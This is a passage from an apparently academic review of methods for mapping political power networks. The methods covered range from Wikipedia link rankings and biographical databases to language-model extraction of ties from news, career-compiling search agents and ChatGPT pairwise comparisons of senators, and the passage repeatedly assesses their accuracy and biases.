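The ranking reflects how much Wikipedia's editors had written about each person up to that date, and how well linked the articles mentioning them were. The head of the FBI ranked below a former governor and a television host, even though he could open an investigation into almost anyone else on the list. Nothing in the ranking indicated that Trump would be president four years later. It also includes only people the researchers chose, mostly from the top results of Google searches for politicians, and John Boehner, then Speaker of the House, is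 missing.

Frahm and colleagues point out that presidents and prime ministers usually rank first. They are often former leaders, however. In early 2013 the sitting leader ranked first in the United States and Russia, but David Cameron ranked second to Tony Blair, and François Hollande second to Nicolas Sarkozy. Angela Merkel, who had been chancellor for more than seven years, ranked third behind Helmut Kohl and Helmut Schmidt, who had lost office in 1982.

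### Strengthening one tie between countries

El Zant and colleagues applied the reduced matrix to 27 members of the European Union and to a second group of 40 countries from around the world. To see how a change in one tie would affect the other countries, they raised the probability of getting from one country's article to another's, scaled the first country's probabilities so that they again added up to 1, and calculated how each country's PageRank changed.

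When Sweden, Denmark or Finland strengthened its tie to another EU country, the other two lost importance. Ireland was the country most affected by Britain's departure from the EU, and closer ties between the United States and Russia reduced the importance of Ukraine. El Zant and colleagues note that a London School of Economics study had reached the same conclusion about Ireland, as had the political scientist Francis Fukuyama about Ukraine.

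Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a reader starting from Sweden next reaches Finland with probability 0.20 and France with probability 0.10. Doubling the figure for France brings the total to 1.10, and dividing every probability by 1.10 to restore a total of 1 lowers Finland's to 0.18. A gain for one country therefore lowers the figures for others, whereas a real government can move closer to France without neglecting Finland. The analysis does show which countries depend most on a given country's links, and so lose most when those links go elsewhere. But it describes links in Wikipedia, and agreement with a few experts on well-known cases is weak evidence that governments would behave the same way.

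### Every language has its own great men

Each edition of Wikipedia has its own editors, whose interests affect rankings based on that edition. In four editions, Frahm and colleagues ranked the leaders who attended the 2012 summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

| Leader | English | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama (United States) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Vladimir Putin (Russia) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
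| Angela Merkel (Germany) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| François Hollande (France) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Stephen Harper (Canada) | 4 | 10 | 7 | 16 |

Harper was equally powerful in every language edition, but the ties between leaders varied. A strong indirect link from Hollande to Merkel in the English edition almost disappeared in the French one. Countries' ranks differed even more between editions. Among the 40 countries that El Zant and colleagues compared, Ukraine ranked last in the English edition and fifth in the Russian, while Egypt ranked 35th in the English and second in the Arabic.

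Earlier studies had used only links between biographies. In *Biographical Social Networks on Wikipedia*, Aragon, Laniado and colleagues (2012) drew a link from one person to another whenever the first person's article linked to the second's, in the 15 largest Wikipedia editions as of September 2011. The English network had 198,190 people and 928,339 links, and the smallest network, the Catalan, had 11,027 people. Few links ran both ways, partly because people often take an interest in somebody who has never heard of them or who died long before.

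In the English edition, George W. Bush had the most incoming links, with 2,123. Elvis Presley had 948, more than the 891 for Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied invasion of Normandy and served two terms as president. Ranking people by betweenness produced odder results. Frank Sinatra ranked first in the Italian edition, Marilyn Monroe in the Norwegian and William Shakespeare in the Russian. Kenneth Branagh, an actor who has filmed several of Shakespeare's plays, came third in the Russian edition.

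Aragon and colleagues compared editions by dividing the number of links that two of them shared by the number found in either. The figure was 0.15 for French and Italian but 0.02 for English and Russian. This exaggerates the difference between the English and Russian editions, because the Russian network had only 34,436 links. Even if the English edition had contained all of them, the figure could not have exceeded 0.04, so a figure of 0.02 means that it contained roughly half. Only 1,738 links appeared in at least 13 of the 15 editions, and a cluster of American presidents was prominent among them. The study started from a list of people with English articles, which favoured the English-speaking world.

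A link between biographies can connect people who lived centuries apart. In *Cultural Anthropology through the Lens of Wikipedia*, Gloor, Marcos and colleagues (2015) therefore drew a tie only between linked people whose lives overlapped. This rule keeps Plutarch's tie to the emperor Nero but removes his tie to King Pyrrhus, who died long before Plutarch was born. Gloor and colleagues built about 4,900 yearly networks from the English Wikipedia, covering 3000 BC to 1950, and used PageRank to find the most central people in each. They then used the number of incoming links as a second criterion to list the 50 most important people of all time.

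Sidney Lee, a Victorian professor who wrote some 800 biographies, ranks third on the English list, between Shakespeare and Jesus. Articles on the people he wrote about cite him, and each citation can include a link. The military historian Ikuhiko Hata ranks first on the Japanese list for the same reason, and Johann Heinrich Zedler, who published an encyclopedia in the 18th century, ranks ninth on the German list. Gloor and colleagues acknowledge that their method of collecting links helped Lee. His rank is the clearest evidence that people can rank highly in such a network because they wrote about others who had far more power.

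The lists also differed in how many of the top 50 belonged to the edition's own culture: 48 in Chinese, 31 each in Japanese and German, and only 10 in English. The Chinese figure is poor evidence of China's outlook because the government there blocks Wikipedia. Hong Kong, with 7 million people, made more edits each month than all of mainland China.

### Six Degrees of Francis Bacon

Many of Lee's biographies appeared in the *Dictionary of National Biography*, which he also edited. Its modern successor, the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, has 58,625 entries. In *Six Degrees of Francis Bacon*, Warren and colleagues (2016) used them to infer who knew whom in Britain between 1500 and 1700. With no ready-made links to collect, they used two programs to find names in the text, applied simple rules to remove many of the false ones, and had people sort out individuals who shared a name.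 This left 13,309 individuals and more than 88 million possible pairs. They inferred the connections from a table of how many times each entry mentioned each person.

Counting co-mentions would have produced many false ties. The Duke of Buckingham and Prince Rupert of the Rhine both knew Charles I, but Buckingham died when Rupert was a child and the two never met. Their names still tend to occur together because entries that discuss Charles often mention both. The researchers needed to know whether an entry's mentions of Buckingham help predict its mentions of Rupert after accounting for how often it mentions Charles.

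The model they used, the Poisson graphical lasso, answers this with an equation for each person. For Rupert it has the form

log(expected mentions of Rupert) = a + b₁ × (mentions of Charles) + b₂ × (mentions of Buckingham) + …

with a term for every other person in the network. If b₁ were 0.5, each further mention of Charles would multiply the expected mentions of Rupert by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Buckingham adds nothing to the prediction, so b₂ should be zero. In practice, an equation with more than 13,000 terms would fit all sorts of coincidences. The lasso prevents much of this by charging a penalty for every coefficient in proportion to its size, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The researchers counted a positive coefficient as a tie.

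They then fitted the model 100 times, each time on a random part of the data, and gave each tie a confidence score equal to the number of runs in which it appeared. To check the results, they chose 12 people, including some difficult cases, and read the entries that mentioned them. The last two columns of the table show recall, first for all ties in each person's own entry and then only for ties to people in the network.

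| Confidence score | Ties inferred | Precision | Recall, all ties | Recall, people in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 5 | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| 60–100 | 28 | 89% | 8% | 17% |
| 40–100 | 107 | 75% | 26% | 51% |

The score measures how stable an inferred tie is when part of the text is missing, so a score of 50 does not mean that the tie has a 50% chance of being real. Subtracting the second row from the third shows that ties with scores from 40 to 59 were right about 70% of the time. Recall was weaker than precision. Half of the ties in these people's entries involved somebody outside the network, often because the researchers had dropped everyone who appeared in fewer than five entries.

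The researchers also asked experts on the period to judge possible ties for the poet John Milton and the political theorist James Harrington. For Milton, the lasso put more true ties near the top of the list than simple correlation did, but for Harrington the methods performed about equally. The experts found it much easier to mark ties as true or false than to rank them by importance, which matters for anyone trying to infer power from such a network. The researchers gave up trying to match the experts' rankings.

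Warren and colleagues point out that their network does not distinguish friends from enemies. But it revealed some well-connected people without entries of their own, including schoolmasters and publishers. One was Edward Sylvester, who ran a grammar school in Oxford. He connected people who became important, which might make him a broker, but teaching them did not necessarily give him power over them.

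### Adding what people had in common

The original model used only people's names and how often they occurred. In *Learning Social Networks from Text Data using Covariate Information*, Yang, Niezink and Nugent (2020) added covariates, which are characteristics that two people might share. A shared characteristic lowers or raises the penalty on a tie between two people, so that less or more evidence is needed to establish the tie. Yang and colleagues estimated these effects from data on 420 people who lived between 1500 and 1575. A shared surname cut the penalty to about 16% of its usual level, and church occupations cut it to about 28%. For two writers the penalty rose by about 45%, perhaps because writers had less need to work together.

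The new model found 99 ties and the old one 122. Yang and colleagues counted a tie as supported if either person's Wikipedia article mentioned the other. By this test, 59 of the new model's ties (59.6%) and 64 of the old model's (52.5%) were supported, so the new model had five fewer supported ties and 18 fewer unsupported ones. Many of the ties it dropped involved Nicholas Bourbon, a French poet who spent one year in England. He had a real connection to Anne Boleyn, but the old model had also wrongly connected him to her acquaintances, the kind of error the new model was meant to prevent.

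The gain is modest, and the test is weak because a mention on Wikipedia is itself only a co-mention. The method can also bias studies of power. If a program accepts ties between relatives on weaker evidence than other ties, and a historian uses the network to show that a few families dominated the court, that finding will partly reflect the program's assumption.

### Keeping the source and the kind of tie

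A historian who doubts one of these inferred ties can't look up the sentence behind it, because it rests on counts across thousands of entries. In *BiographyNet*, Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues (2018) used programs to extract professions, family relations and events, including who took part, when and where, from about 125,000 Dutch biographies of 76,000 people. The programs link each fact to the exact words it came from. The project also keeps a record of how the data was processed, which historians call *provenance*, because a mistake may come from the biographer or from the software.

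Fokkens and colleagues argue that overall accuracy can hide errors that matter for a particular study. A program that assigns every ambiguous place name to the location nearest the Netherlands will nearly always be right, because most of the people described are Dutch. This rule will do no harm in a study of where officials in The Hague were born, but it would be disastrous in a study of officials overseas, because the Dutch named many colonial settlements after towns at home. With provenance information, a historian can discover the problem by checking a few cases.

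The China Biographical Database goes further in recording what kind of tie connects two people. The historian Robert Hartwell began it to study the families and social networks of the Chinese elite, and it covered more than 25,000 people when he left it to the Harvard-Yenching Institute, according to *Harvesting Big Biographical Data for Chinese History*. By May 2026 it covered about 658,000, mostly from the 7th to the 19th centuries. *CBDB Sources* lists the texts it draws on, which include dynastic histories, epitaphs, local gazetteers, lists of office-holders, and letters and prefaces that show who was in touch with whom. Yang and colleagues describe how the project's staff extracted relations from such texts: they listed all the phrases that could express one, such as "A is friends with B", and had a program search for them.

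The database records kinship separately from other social associations, along with the offices people held and how they entered government, for example by passing the civil-service examinations or through a privilege that let officials place their relatives. A researcher can therefore study whether men who entered through their families rose higher than men who passed the examinations, which would be impossible with a ranking based only on unlabeled links.

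Language models have since made it much cheaper to label ties. *A City of Millions* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) used one to extract 70,509 networks from books in Project Gutenberg, an online library, and label each tie as positive, negative or neutral. The labels were correct 81% of the time in a test that used only fiction, but most of the books that the researchers could classify were nonfiction.

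### Fame, editors' interest and power

None of these projects has tested its network against an independent measure of power. Frahm and colleagues cite the agreement between Wikipedia's PageRank and Michael Hart's list of the most influential people in history, but that list is one man's judgement of historical importance. They also dismiss the ranking by Aragon and colleagues as strange and unrealistic, without saying what a realistic ranking would have to match. The checks on *Six Degrees of Francis Bacon* were more careful, but they tested only whether two people had a relationship, so they did not distinguish a master and servant from two equals.

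The rankings of people on Wikipedia are best read as measures of fame, shaped by what each edition's editors like to write about. High office makes people famous, so fame and power overlap most at the very top. Lower down, fame is a poorer guide to power, as the FBI director's rank shows, and a ranking by fame is least reliable for the people an outsider would most need help identifying.

Because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, researchers could test the ranking properly by calculating it month by month and checking whether people rise when they gain an office and fall when they lose it. Ban and colleagues did a similar test with newspapers and found that coverage of Speakers of the House rose when they took the post and fell when they left it. An encyclopedia would probably be worse at showing the loss of office, because newspapers write less about politicians who have left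 office, while Wikipedia's links to former leaders such as Helmut Schmidt remain.

Biographical dictionaries have a similar bias, because their editors select people for being well known. Fokkens and colleagues mention one exception among their Dutch sources, a work that covers every member of Amsterdam's city council. A network built from it would at least include the obscure councillors, whose votes counted the same as those of the famous ones.

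## Networks extracted from news by language models

A news article usually states what one person did to another, which an encyclopedia link does not. Newspapers also report events within a day or so, including the appointments and dismissals of people too obscure for an encyclopedia. No team could read every article, so for several decades researchers have used programs to turn news into records of who did what to whom.

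### Event databases

The earlier projects mostly recorded events between countries or types of actor, not ties between named people. An entry in GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, might record that a Chinese business did something to a foreign government. GDELT grows by about 63 million records a year, according to *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025). The defence company Lockheed Martin ran a rival, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS).

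Programs of this generation matched the text against dictionaries of words and patterns, so they made mistakes when a word had two meanings. "Protest" can refer to a march or to a candidate objecting to a rival's remark. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) examined how well databases built with such programs worked. Singer's *Study*, a Northeastern University news report on that research, gives the results for protests in Latin America. Only 21% of the protests in GDELT were real. ICEWS did better but counted some protests more than once, and it agreed with SPEED, a partly hand-coded database, on just 10.3% of protests.

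GDELT's accuracy was still poor years later. For the 2025 study, three researchers compared 1,200 records from 2021 with the original articles. The entries for participants and event types were right about 55% of the time, even when incomplete entries were counted as correct. Up to 20% of the records were duplicates. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* reports that GDELT needed a lot of work, including machine translation, further automatic classification and human coding, before it was usable for a study of protests in six European countries.

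POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, replaced the public ICEWS data in April 2023, according to slides from Parus Analytics. It learns each category from 250 to 500 examples instead of a dictionary, and reads whole passages instead of single sentences. It also has fewer categories to confuse, with 18 event types in place of more than 250 codes, as *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) explains.

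Language models can also compile such a database themselves. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the web for the important events between two countries in a given year and score each from −10 (extreme conflict) to +10 (extreme cooperation). The database contains 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024. It has only six for the United States and Russia in 2022, ranging from American military aid to Ukraine (−8) to a prisoner exchange (+7).

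Fan had two people reconstruct the events for 200 pairs of countries and years without seeing the model's answers. Their yearly scores correlated with the model's at 0.80 and with each other's at 0.76, and only three of the model's 856 events were fabricated. This is a much better record than GDELT's, but the task is easier because many sources cover a major event between two countries, whereas a tie between a politician and a bank director may appear in a single article.

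### From a sentence to a graph

Solovev and Lasser's program looks for ties of that second kind. In an invented example, a Polish newspaper reports on a state steel company: "On Monday the supervisory board of Wistal dismissed its chief executive, Marek Zieliński, whom Anna Wiśniewska had criticised."

News archives also contain tables, registers and bare headlines, so the program first drops anything under 20 words and uses a classifier to reject text that isn't prose. This left 266,754 of the 300,000 Austrian articles and 410,358 of the 500,000 Polish ones. The Wistal article is ordinary prose and passes.

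A small model then finds the names and gives each name one of seven broad labels, such as person, company or political party. In Polish, names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the article has "Marka Zielińskiego" for the man and "Wistalu" for the company. The model marks the names without converting them to their base forms.

For entity linking, the program searches an index of 14.8 million Wikidata entries for exact names and their inflected forms, similar spellings, and entries that fit the context. Suppose an article mentions Marek Zieliński, an engineer who has run several state firms, and the search also finds a footballer with the same name. A language model receives both entries along with the article and should choose the engineer. If Wikidata had only the footballer, the model should answer 0, which leaves the man's identity open.

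The same language model extracts the relations. It reads the whole article and has a list of 111 types of entity and 102 types of relation to choose from. While it writes, a technique called guided decoding blocks any next word that would break the required format or name a relation not on the list. This guarantees a valid label but not a correct one. The sentence about Wistal should produce three records:

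| From | Relation | To | Sign | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek Zieliński | dismissed from | Wistal | negative | event, on Monday |
| Wistal | chief executive officer | Marek Zieliński | neutral | state, ending on Monday |
| Anna Wiśniewska | criticizes | Marek Zieliński | negative | no date given |

The model takes the sign from how the article presents the relation, and it can work out which Monday the article means from its publication date. But only 10.3% of the relations in the Polish graph have an explicit start date and 2.3% an end date, so someone who wanted to know who ran Wistal in a particular year would often have to rely on the dates of the articles. After extraction, a simple check reverses any relation that the model has written backwards, such as Wistal being dismissed from Zieliński.

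Finally, the program merges the records from all the articles into one graph. If twenty articles describe Zieliński as chief executive, they become one tie with a count of twenty. The program keeps events separate for each article, so three reports of his dismissal remain three dismissals. It identifies a person without a Wikidata entry by name alone, so two unlisted people called Anna Wiśniewska would become one node. If it links a person to Wikidata in one article but not in another, it creates two nodes for them. This is a serious problem because only 19.2% of the Austrian nodes and 15.8% of the Polish ones have a Wikidata identifier, though the share is much higher among prominent people and organisations.

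Even a perfect extraction would not show who had the power to remove Zieliński, because the article doesn't contain that information. Wiśniewska may have told the board to dismiss him, or she may have had no influence on its decision.

### How many of the relations are right

Solovev and Lasser first tested relation extraction by itself, giving several models the same German articles with the names and possible identities already prepared. The largest model, with 397 billion weights, did best, with an F1 of 63.5% on 74 articles (77.8% precision and 53.7% recall). A model with 27 billion weights was slightly more precise, at 79.7%, but found only 44.9% of the relations. In these *semantic* scores, a relation counted as correct if a language model judged that the article supported it, even when the label was looser than the human annotator's.

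The Polish test was harder because the program also had to find and link the names. The program used a newer model for the relations. The human reference contained 1,094 facts from 100 articles, and the program found 539 of them, a recall of 49.3%. It also found 186 facts that the articles supported but that were missing from the reference. These 725 facts made up 57.4% of what it returned, so about 540 of its claims had no support in the articles. The F1 was 53.0%.

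Requiring the exact label lowered the F1 to 35.2%. Under that standard, a program would get no credit for recording Zieliński as Wistal's employee instead of its chief executive, a distinction that matters a lot in a study of power.

The model did better on 20 Polish articles when the researchers gave it definitions for all 102 relation types and hints about their direction, then had it check its claims against the article and remove the unsupported ones. In this table, a relation counts as correct for F1 only if its label matches exactly.

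| Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.7% | 32.2% | 37.1% |
| With definitions and hints | 55.8% | 41.8% | 47.8% |
| With definitions, hints and checking | 72.1% | 38.5% | 50.2% |

Checking removed many false claims but also a few true ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who plans to make claims about a named person. But the sample was only 20 articles, and language models did much of the judging. All the scores come from articles used during development, so the program may do worse on new ones. None of the scores measures whether the program chose the right person, sign or date.

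The labels may depend on details that should not matter, such as the order in which the categories are listed. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to sort political events into 15 categories. The rules are subtle: announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging one is a protest, and ending one after negotiations is a concession. Given only the category names, the models had an average F1 of 0.457. A codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. However, reversing the order of the codebook's entries, without changing their wording, changed 21.2% of the answers.

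These were small models with seven to nine billion weights, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, a list of 102 relation types could have the same weakness, and reordering it would be a simple way to check. An older system that used a decision tree to work through hand-written hypotheses scored 0.824 on the same task, so a general-purpose language model is not necessarily the best tool for it.

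### A party's rise and break-up in Austria

Because error rates were this high, Solovev and Lasser did not assume the graphs were accurate. Their Austrian study follows the Alliance for the Future of Austria (BZÖ), which Jörg Haider formed in April 2005 by splitting from the far-right Freedom Party. Haider died in a car crash in October 2008. The BZÖ's branch in the state of Carinthia broke away in December 2009, and the party lost all its seats in the national parliament in 2013.

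The graph has 485,523 nodes and 967,582 relations. Before analysing it, the researchers merged 38 variants of nine parties' names. They chose 29 people associated with the BZÖ and merged 68 variants of their names, such as those with a title or an abbreviated first name. They also set aside surnames that appeared alone and went back to the articles to correct mistaken identities and reversed relations.

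The corrected graph closely matches the party's history. Mentions of the BZÖ start abruptly in 2005, peak at 5,118 in the election year of 2006 and fall almost ninefold between 2013 and 2017. In December 2009, coverage of the Carinthian bank Hypo Alpe Adria surges around its nationalisation on the 14th, and coverage of the breakaway party picks up on the 16th, the day the party was announced. The researchers also recorded which party each of the 29 people appeared with most often. This record showed their moves into other parties about a year late.

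However, these findings do little to justify relation extraction. The party's rise and fall was measured by counting mentions, and the 29 people's careers were traced through co-mentions, the cruder method that relation extraction was meant to improve on.

In one comparison that used the extracted relations, Solovev and Lasser matched each of the 29 people in the BZÖ group with an office-holder from another party who had a similar presence in the press. They then counted relations that involved investigations, rulings or disputed statements. The median number of these relations per article was 6.9 times as high for the BZÖ group as for the other group. When they also counted criticism, which is much more common, the ratio fell to 1.6. The BZÖ politicians therefore stood out mainly for legal trouble and disputed claims, which simple co-mentions would not have shown.

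The researchers also ran an algorithm that groups nodes with many ties among them. It put Haider, several Carinthian politicians and the Hypo bank in one community, and courts convicted three of those politicians in separate cases. The articles run to the end of 2017, so they include coverage of some of the proceedings. That coverage may have created ties, so the result does not show that the graph could have predicted the convictions. The bank's placement was also unstable, because it moved to another community when the researchers removed nine stray surnames.

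The graph was much worse at the simpler task of listing who held which office, where fewer than a fifth of its entries matched Wikidata. Individual errors matter more for a claim about one person's job than for a pattern based on thousands of articles, which can hold even if many entries are wrong.

### State firms and party conflict in Poland

The Polish graph covers 1997 to 2025 and has 662,411 nodes and about 1.37 million relations from 34 news outlets. The signs on its ties proved essential. An algorithm that ignored them put Donald Tusk and Jarosław Kaczyński in the same community, because it treated criticism as a connection like any other. Tusk leads Civic Platform and Kaczyński leads Law and Justice, bitter rivals that have dominated Polish politics since 2005.

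Solovev and Lasser then classed criticism and opposition as hostile relations and support as friendly. Between leading politicians of the two camps they found 507 hostile relations and 12 friendly ones. Across all five camps, half of the relations within a camp were friendly, compared with 8.6% of those between camps.

The researchers assigned 18 politicians to the camps by hand because the party memberships extracted by the program were unreliable. The program sometimes recorded an opponent of Law and Justice as a member of it because of a phrase such as "X criticised Y's party". The analysis also took its signs from the type of relation rather than from the model's reading of each article, so the result does not show how good that reading is.

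The second finding concerns patronage at state-owned companies, where new governments often replace the managers. The oil company Orlen had ties to 6,428 other nodes and the bank PKO BP to 3,900, both more than Tusk, who had the most of any politician at 3,796. Among organisations with many economic ties, the median for 13 state firms was about one politician or official for every 190 such ties, compared with about one for every 400 at 120 other organisations. Leadership turnover was highest in 2024, just after a coalition led by Civic Platform replaced the Law and Justice government. The graph has 287 leadership relations at the major state firms for that year, compared with 225 in 2017, an earlier busy year.

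The count overstates turnover because it treats each article's report of a dismissal as a separate event, so its 123 dismissals involve only 70 people. It is also not adjusted for the number of articles, which also peaked in 2024. A dense set of ties between politics and business does not prove patronage either. Among pairs connected in seven different ways, Poland and the European Commission had the most relations, which reflects diplomacy. Solovev and Lasser say that calling a network "rent-seeking" is an interpretation of the graph, not something the program measures.

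Both studies recovered patterns that historians and journalists had already described, but the researchers had used that knowledge to choose which nodes (people, parties and firms) to correct. The results are reasonable evidence that the program preserves the broad structure of the news, but weaker evidence that it could reveal an unknown coalition, because nobody would know which nodes to correct and errors in individual ties can compound across a network.

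### Ties compared with votes

A more demanding test compares the extracted ties with behaviour recorded outside the articles. *A frustratingly easy way of extracting political networks from text* (Bro, 2025) does this with votes in the lower house of Chile's congress. Deputies with a friendly tie in the news should vote the same way more often than deputies with a neutral tie, and deputies with a hostile tie less often.

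Bro started with 42,385 news items from November 2021 to September 2023. To save money, he kept only the shortest tenth or so, and of those only the 1,009 that mentioned at least two of the 155 deputies. He gave GPT-4 each item with a list of the deputies' names, and in a single step it matched the names, extracted the relations and labelled them positive, negative or neutral. Entity linking is much easier with a fixed list than with millions of Wikidata entries, but the list excludes every donor, minister and party official who isn't a deputy.

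The resulting network had 152 deputies and 12,181 relations. For each pair of deputies, Bro calculated the share of votes on which they agreed, excluding votes in which either was absent or abstained. He then tested whether the relations predicted agreement after controlling for whether the deputies shared a party, a region or a broad ideological camp.

Pairs with a negative tie agreed less often than pairs with a neutral one, by 0.415 standard deviations. The comparison controlled for party and ideology, so the negative ties captured more than disagreement between left and right. Positive ties had no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative (−0.060) rather than positive. Bro noticed that GPT-4 had labelled phrases such as "collaborated with" as neutral, which may partly explain this result. The short articles may also have left out the more complicated deals and pacts that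 longer ones describe.

Bro also used simulated walks along the ties to measure how far apart deputies were in the whole network. When the walks ignored whether ties were friendly or hostile, each extra standard deviation of distance was associated with 0.116 standard deviations less agreement. When the walks favoured friendly ties and never crossed hostile ones, the figure rose to 0.211. The signs of the ties were therefore informative, even though positive ties did not predict agreement on their own. Sharing an ideological camp was associated with about one standard deviation more agreement, so it is much more useful than network distance for predicting votes.

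This is better evidence than recovering a familiar story, because GPT-4 was not given the voting records. However, the study does not rule out recall from training data, which may have identified certain deputies as opponents. Agreement also does not show who controls whom, as Dahl found when he ranked senators by their votes.

### Programs that compile biographies

News coverage of officials who work quietly is patchy, but government announcements, local papers and organisations' websites may still record their careers. To collect this information, Zhu and colleagues built an *agent*, a language model that can run searches, open web pages and choose its next step based on what it has found so far. For example, discovering that the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim once headed the United Nations Environment Programme helps the agent find his later posts, which a search for his name alone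 might miss.

The agent keeps a running report with links to its sources. Once the report seems complete, a language model turns it into a table of posts, organisations and dates. Researching a typical official takes 15 to 25 searches and costs about $0.21.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two stages separately. To test the coding, they had several language models read the pages of 197 Chinese officials on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. The officials ranged from mayors and department heads up to ministers, and trained assistants had already coded their careers from the same pages. The best models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants had, and cost about $0.13 per official instead of $6.25. People tend to skip minor posts in a long career, and the models did so less often.

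To test the agent's searches, the researchers compared its reports with Wikipedia pages for 198 American politicians and 200 ministers from other, mostly wealthy, countries. Using the reports instead of the pages raised recall by 31.4 percentage points and F1 by 14.7, but lowered precision by 5.2. When the researchers blocked Wikipedia and similar sites, F1 was still 11.7 points higher than with the Wikipedia pages. The extra facts were mostly early jobs, concurrent posts and positions outside politics, where future allies often first meet.

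A further experiment showed why the agent writes a report instead of passing on everything it finds. The full text of all the pages came to about 300,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person. Coding directly from it improved F1 by only 4.5 points over coding from Wikipedia, compared with 10.4 points for selected passages a tenth as long. Both texts contained the same evidence, but the models missed more of it in the longer one.

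The recall figures are probably too high, because the answer key contains only facts that at least one of the compared methods had found and that a language model had then verified. A post that every method missed therefore does not count against any of them. The verification seems sound, since two human reviewers in the Chinese study agreed with 94% of the 500 judgements they checked.

Sources also differ between countries. When Zhu and colleagues ran the agent on the Chinese officials, 78% of the pages it retrieved came from the news media or the government, and hardly any came from independent databases or campaign groups. Where the state controls the press, a biography compiled from such pages is largely the official version of a career. It can give the correct posts and dates but leave out the patron who arranged the appointments.

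To turn careers into a network, researchers usually apply an overlap rule, which connects two people who worked in the same organisation at the same time. Ngo (2026) is using this approach in *Webs of Power* for cabinets in autocracies from 1990 to 2015. A small language model extracts schools, jobs and relatives from biographies, people correct the output, and shared workplaces and family relations become the ties. Wenig collected similar raw data for Kuwait in *Extracting Elite Career Data from Arabic CVs*, taking 6,401 career entries from the CVs of 1,087 members of the elite. Wenig's model ran without failure on 97.5% of the CVs, but that figure does not measure how many entries are correct.

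Zhang and Landry, in *From RAGs to riches*, warn that overlap rules can exaggerate how connected an elite is, since colleagues need not be friends or allies. Counting only documented contacts creates a different bias, because some people's contacts are much better documented than others'. Zhang and Landry therefore call ties based on overlap *formal* and distinguish them from friendship and patronage. Their data come from a printed register of party and government posts in Hebei and Tianjin from 1921 to 1987. The register lists minor officials as well as famous ones, but contains only the formal side of their relationships.

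## What language models learn about power without being asked to map it

Zhang and Landry needed a printed register for their mapping, and Solovev and Lasser needed a news archive. A language model's internal knowledge requires neither, because it forms as the model learns to predict the next word.

Suppose the training text includes several articles about Marek Zieliński, the fictional head of the steel company Wistal. One begins "The chief executive of Wistal, Marek", and others mention "Wistal's boss" or "the company that Zieliński runs". Adjusting the model's weights to link Zieliński to Wistal improves predictions for all these articles, so training repeatedly reinforces the link. Later updates may undo a change that fits only the wording of one article.

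The weights pick up conflict and dependence in the same way. If Anna Wiśniewska has spent years attacking Zieliński, "resignation" is a likely next word after "Wiśniewska again called for his". If a foundation gets most of its money from Wistal, the company's name is likely to follow "the foundation, which depends on". The model stores such links only as far as they help predict text, so it learns most about people who appear in many articles. It also absorbs any mistakes that the articles share.

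A language model may combine statements from different articles. Suppose one article reports that Wiśniewska's brother chairs a bank, and another that the bank is Wistal's main lender, but no article connects Wiśniewska with the loan. A model that stored each statement as a separate pair of names would have to retrieve one and then the other to make the connection. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of storage, in which the model gives each name a position, represented by a long list of numbers, and the positions reflect the whole pattern of links. Two names can therefore be related in the model even if no training text contains both. In one case, this reduced a hard problem with many steps of reasoning to a single easy step. The researchers can't fully explain why models store names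 this way even when storing separate pairs would be simpler.

This kind of closeness suggests that two people are connected but doesn't show how, and it can mislead. The Duke of Buckingham and Prince Rupert were both close to Charles I but never met.

### Asking a model to compare senators

The most direct way to find out what a model has stored is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT which of two United States senators was more liberal or more conservative, giving only each senator's name, party and state. They asked about all 5,151 possible pairs of the 102 senators who served between 2019 and 2021, three times for each pair. They used pairs because ChatGPT often left senators out or gave inconsistent answers when asked to rank the whole Senate. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, which is now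 several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the method works with any model.

To turn the answers into a scale, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rate players from the results of their matches. A senator "beats" another when ChatGPT picks them as the more conservative of the two. Each senator i has a score λᵢ, and

log(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)) = λᵢ − λⱼ.

Suppose Senator A has a score of 2.1 and Senator B has a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.1, so the odds that A beats B are e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, and A should win 75% of their comparisons. If Senator C has a score of 0.3, B should beat C with odds of about 2 to 1, and A should beat C with odds of about 6 to 1. Real answers are never this consistent, so a program searches for the scores that make the whole set of answers most probable. Bamman and colleagues used the same curve to rank Assyrian merchants,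 but they used the order of names in a letter instead of ChatGPT's answers.

Wu and colleagues compared their scale with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure that places lawmakers from liberal to conservative based on their votes. The correlation was 0.967 across the whole Senate, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The first figure overstates what the model had learned about individuals, because the question gave each senator's party, and every Republican had a more conservative voting record than every Democrat. The two rankings differed a lot among Republicans. ChatGPT's answers placed Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, as the second most conservative senator, while his votes placed him 38th.

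Wu and colleagues think that such gaps reflect senators' public statements about Donald Trump and his nominees, which voting records do not capture. The model's scale was also closer to senators' reputations than to their votes. An earlier survey asked 1,110 political activists to compare senators in pairs. When Wu and colleagues controlled for the other measures, their scale correlated at 0.62 with the activists' views and at 0.44 with the voting records. In effect, they used ChatGPT the way Floyd Hunter used his informants in Atlanta, and Scott's objection to Hunter, that the answers measure how the people concerned are perceived, applies here too.

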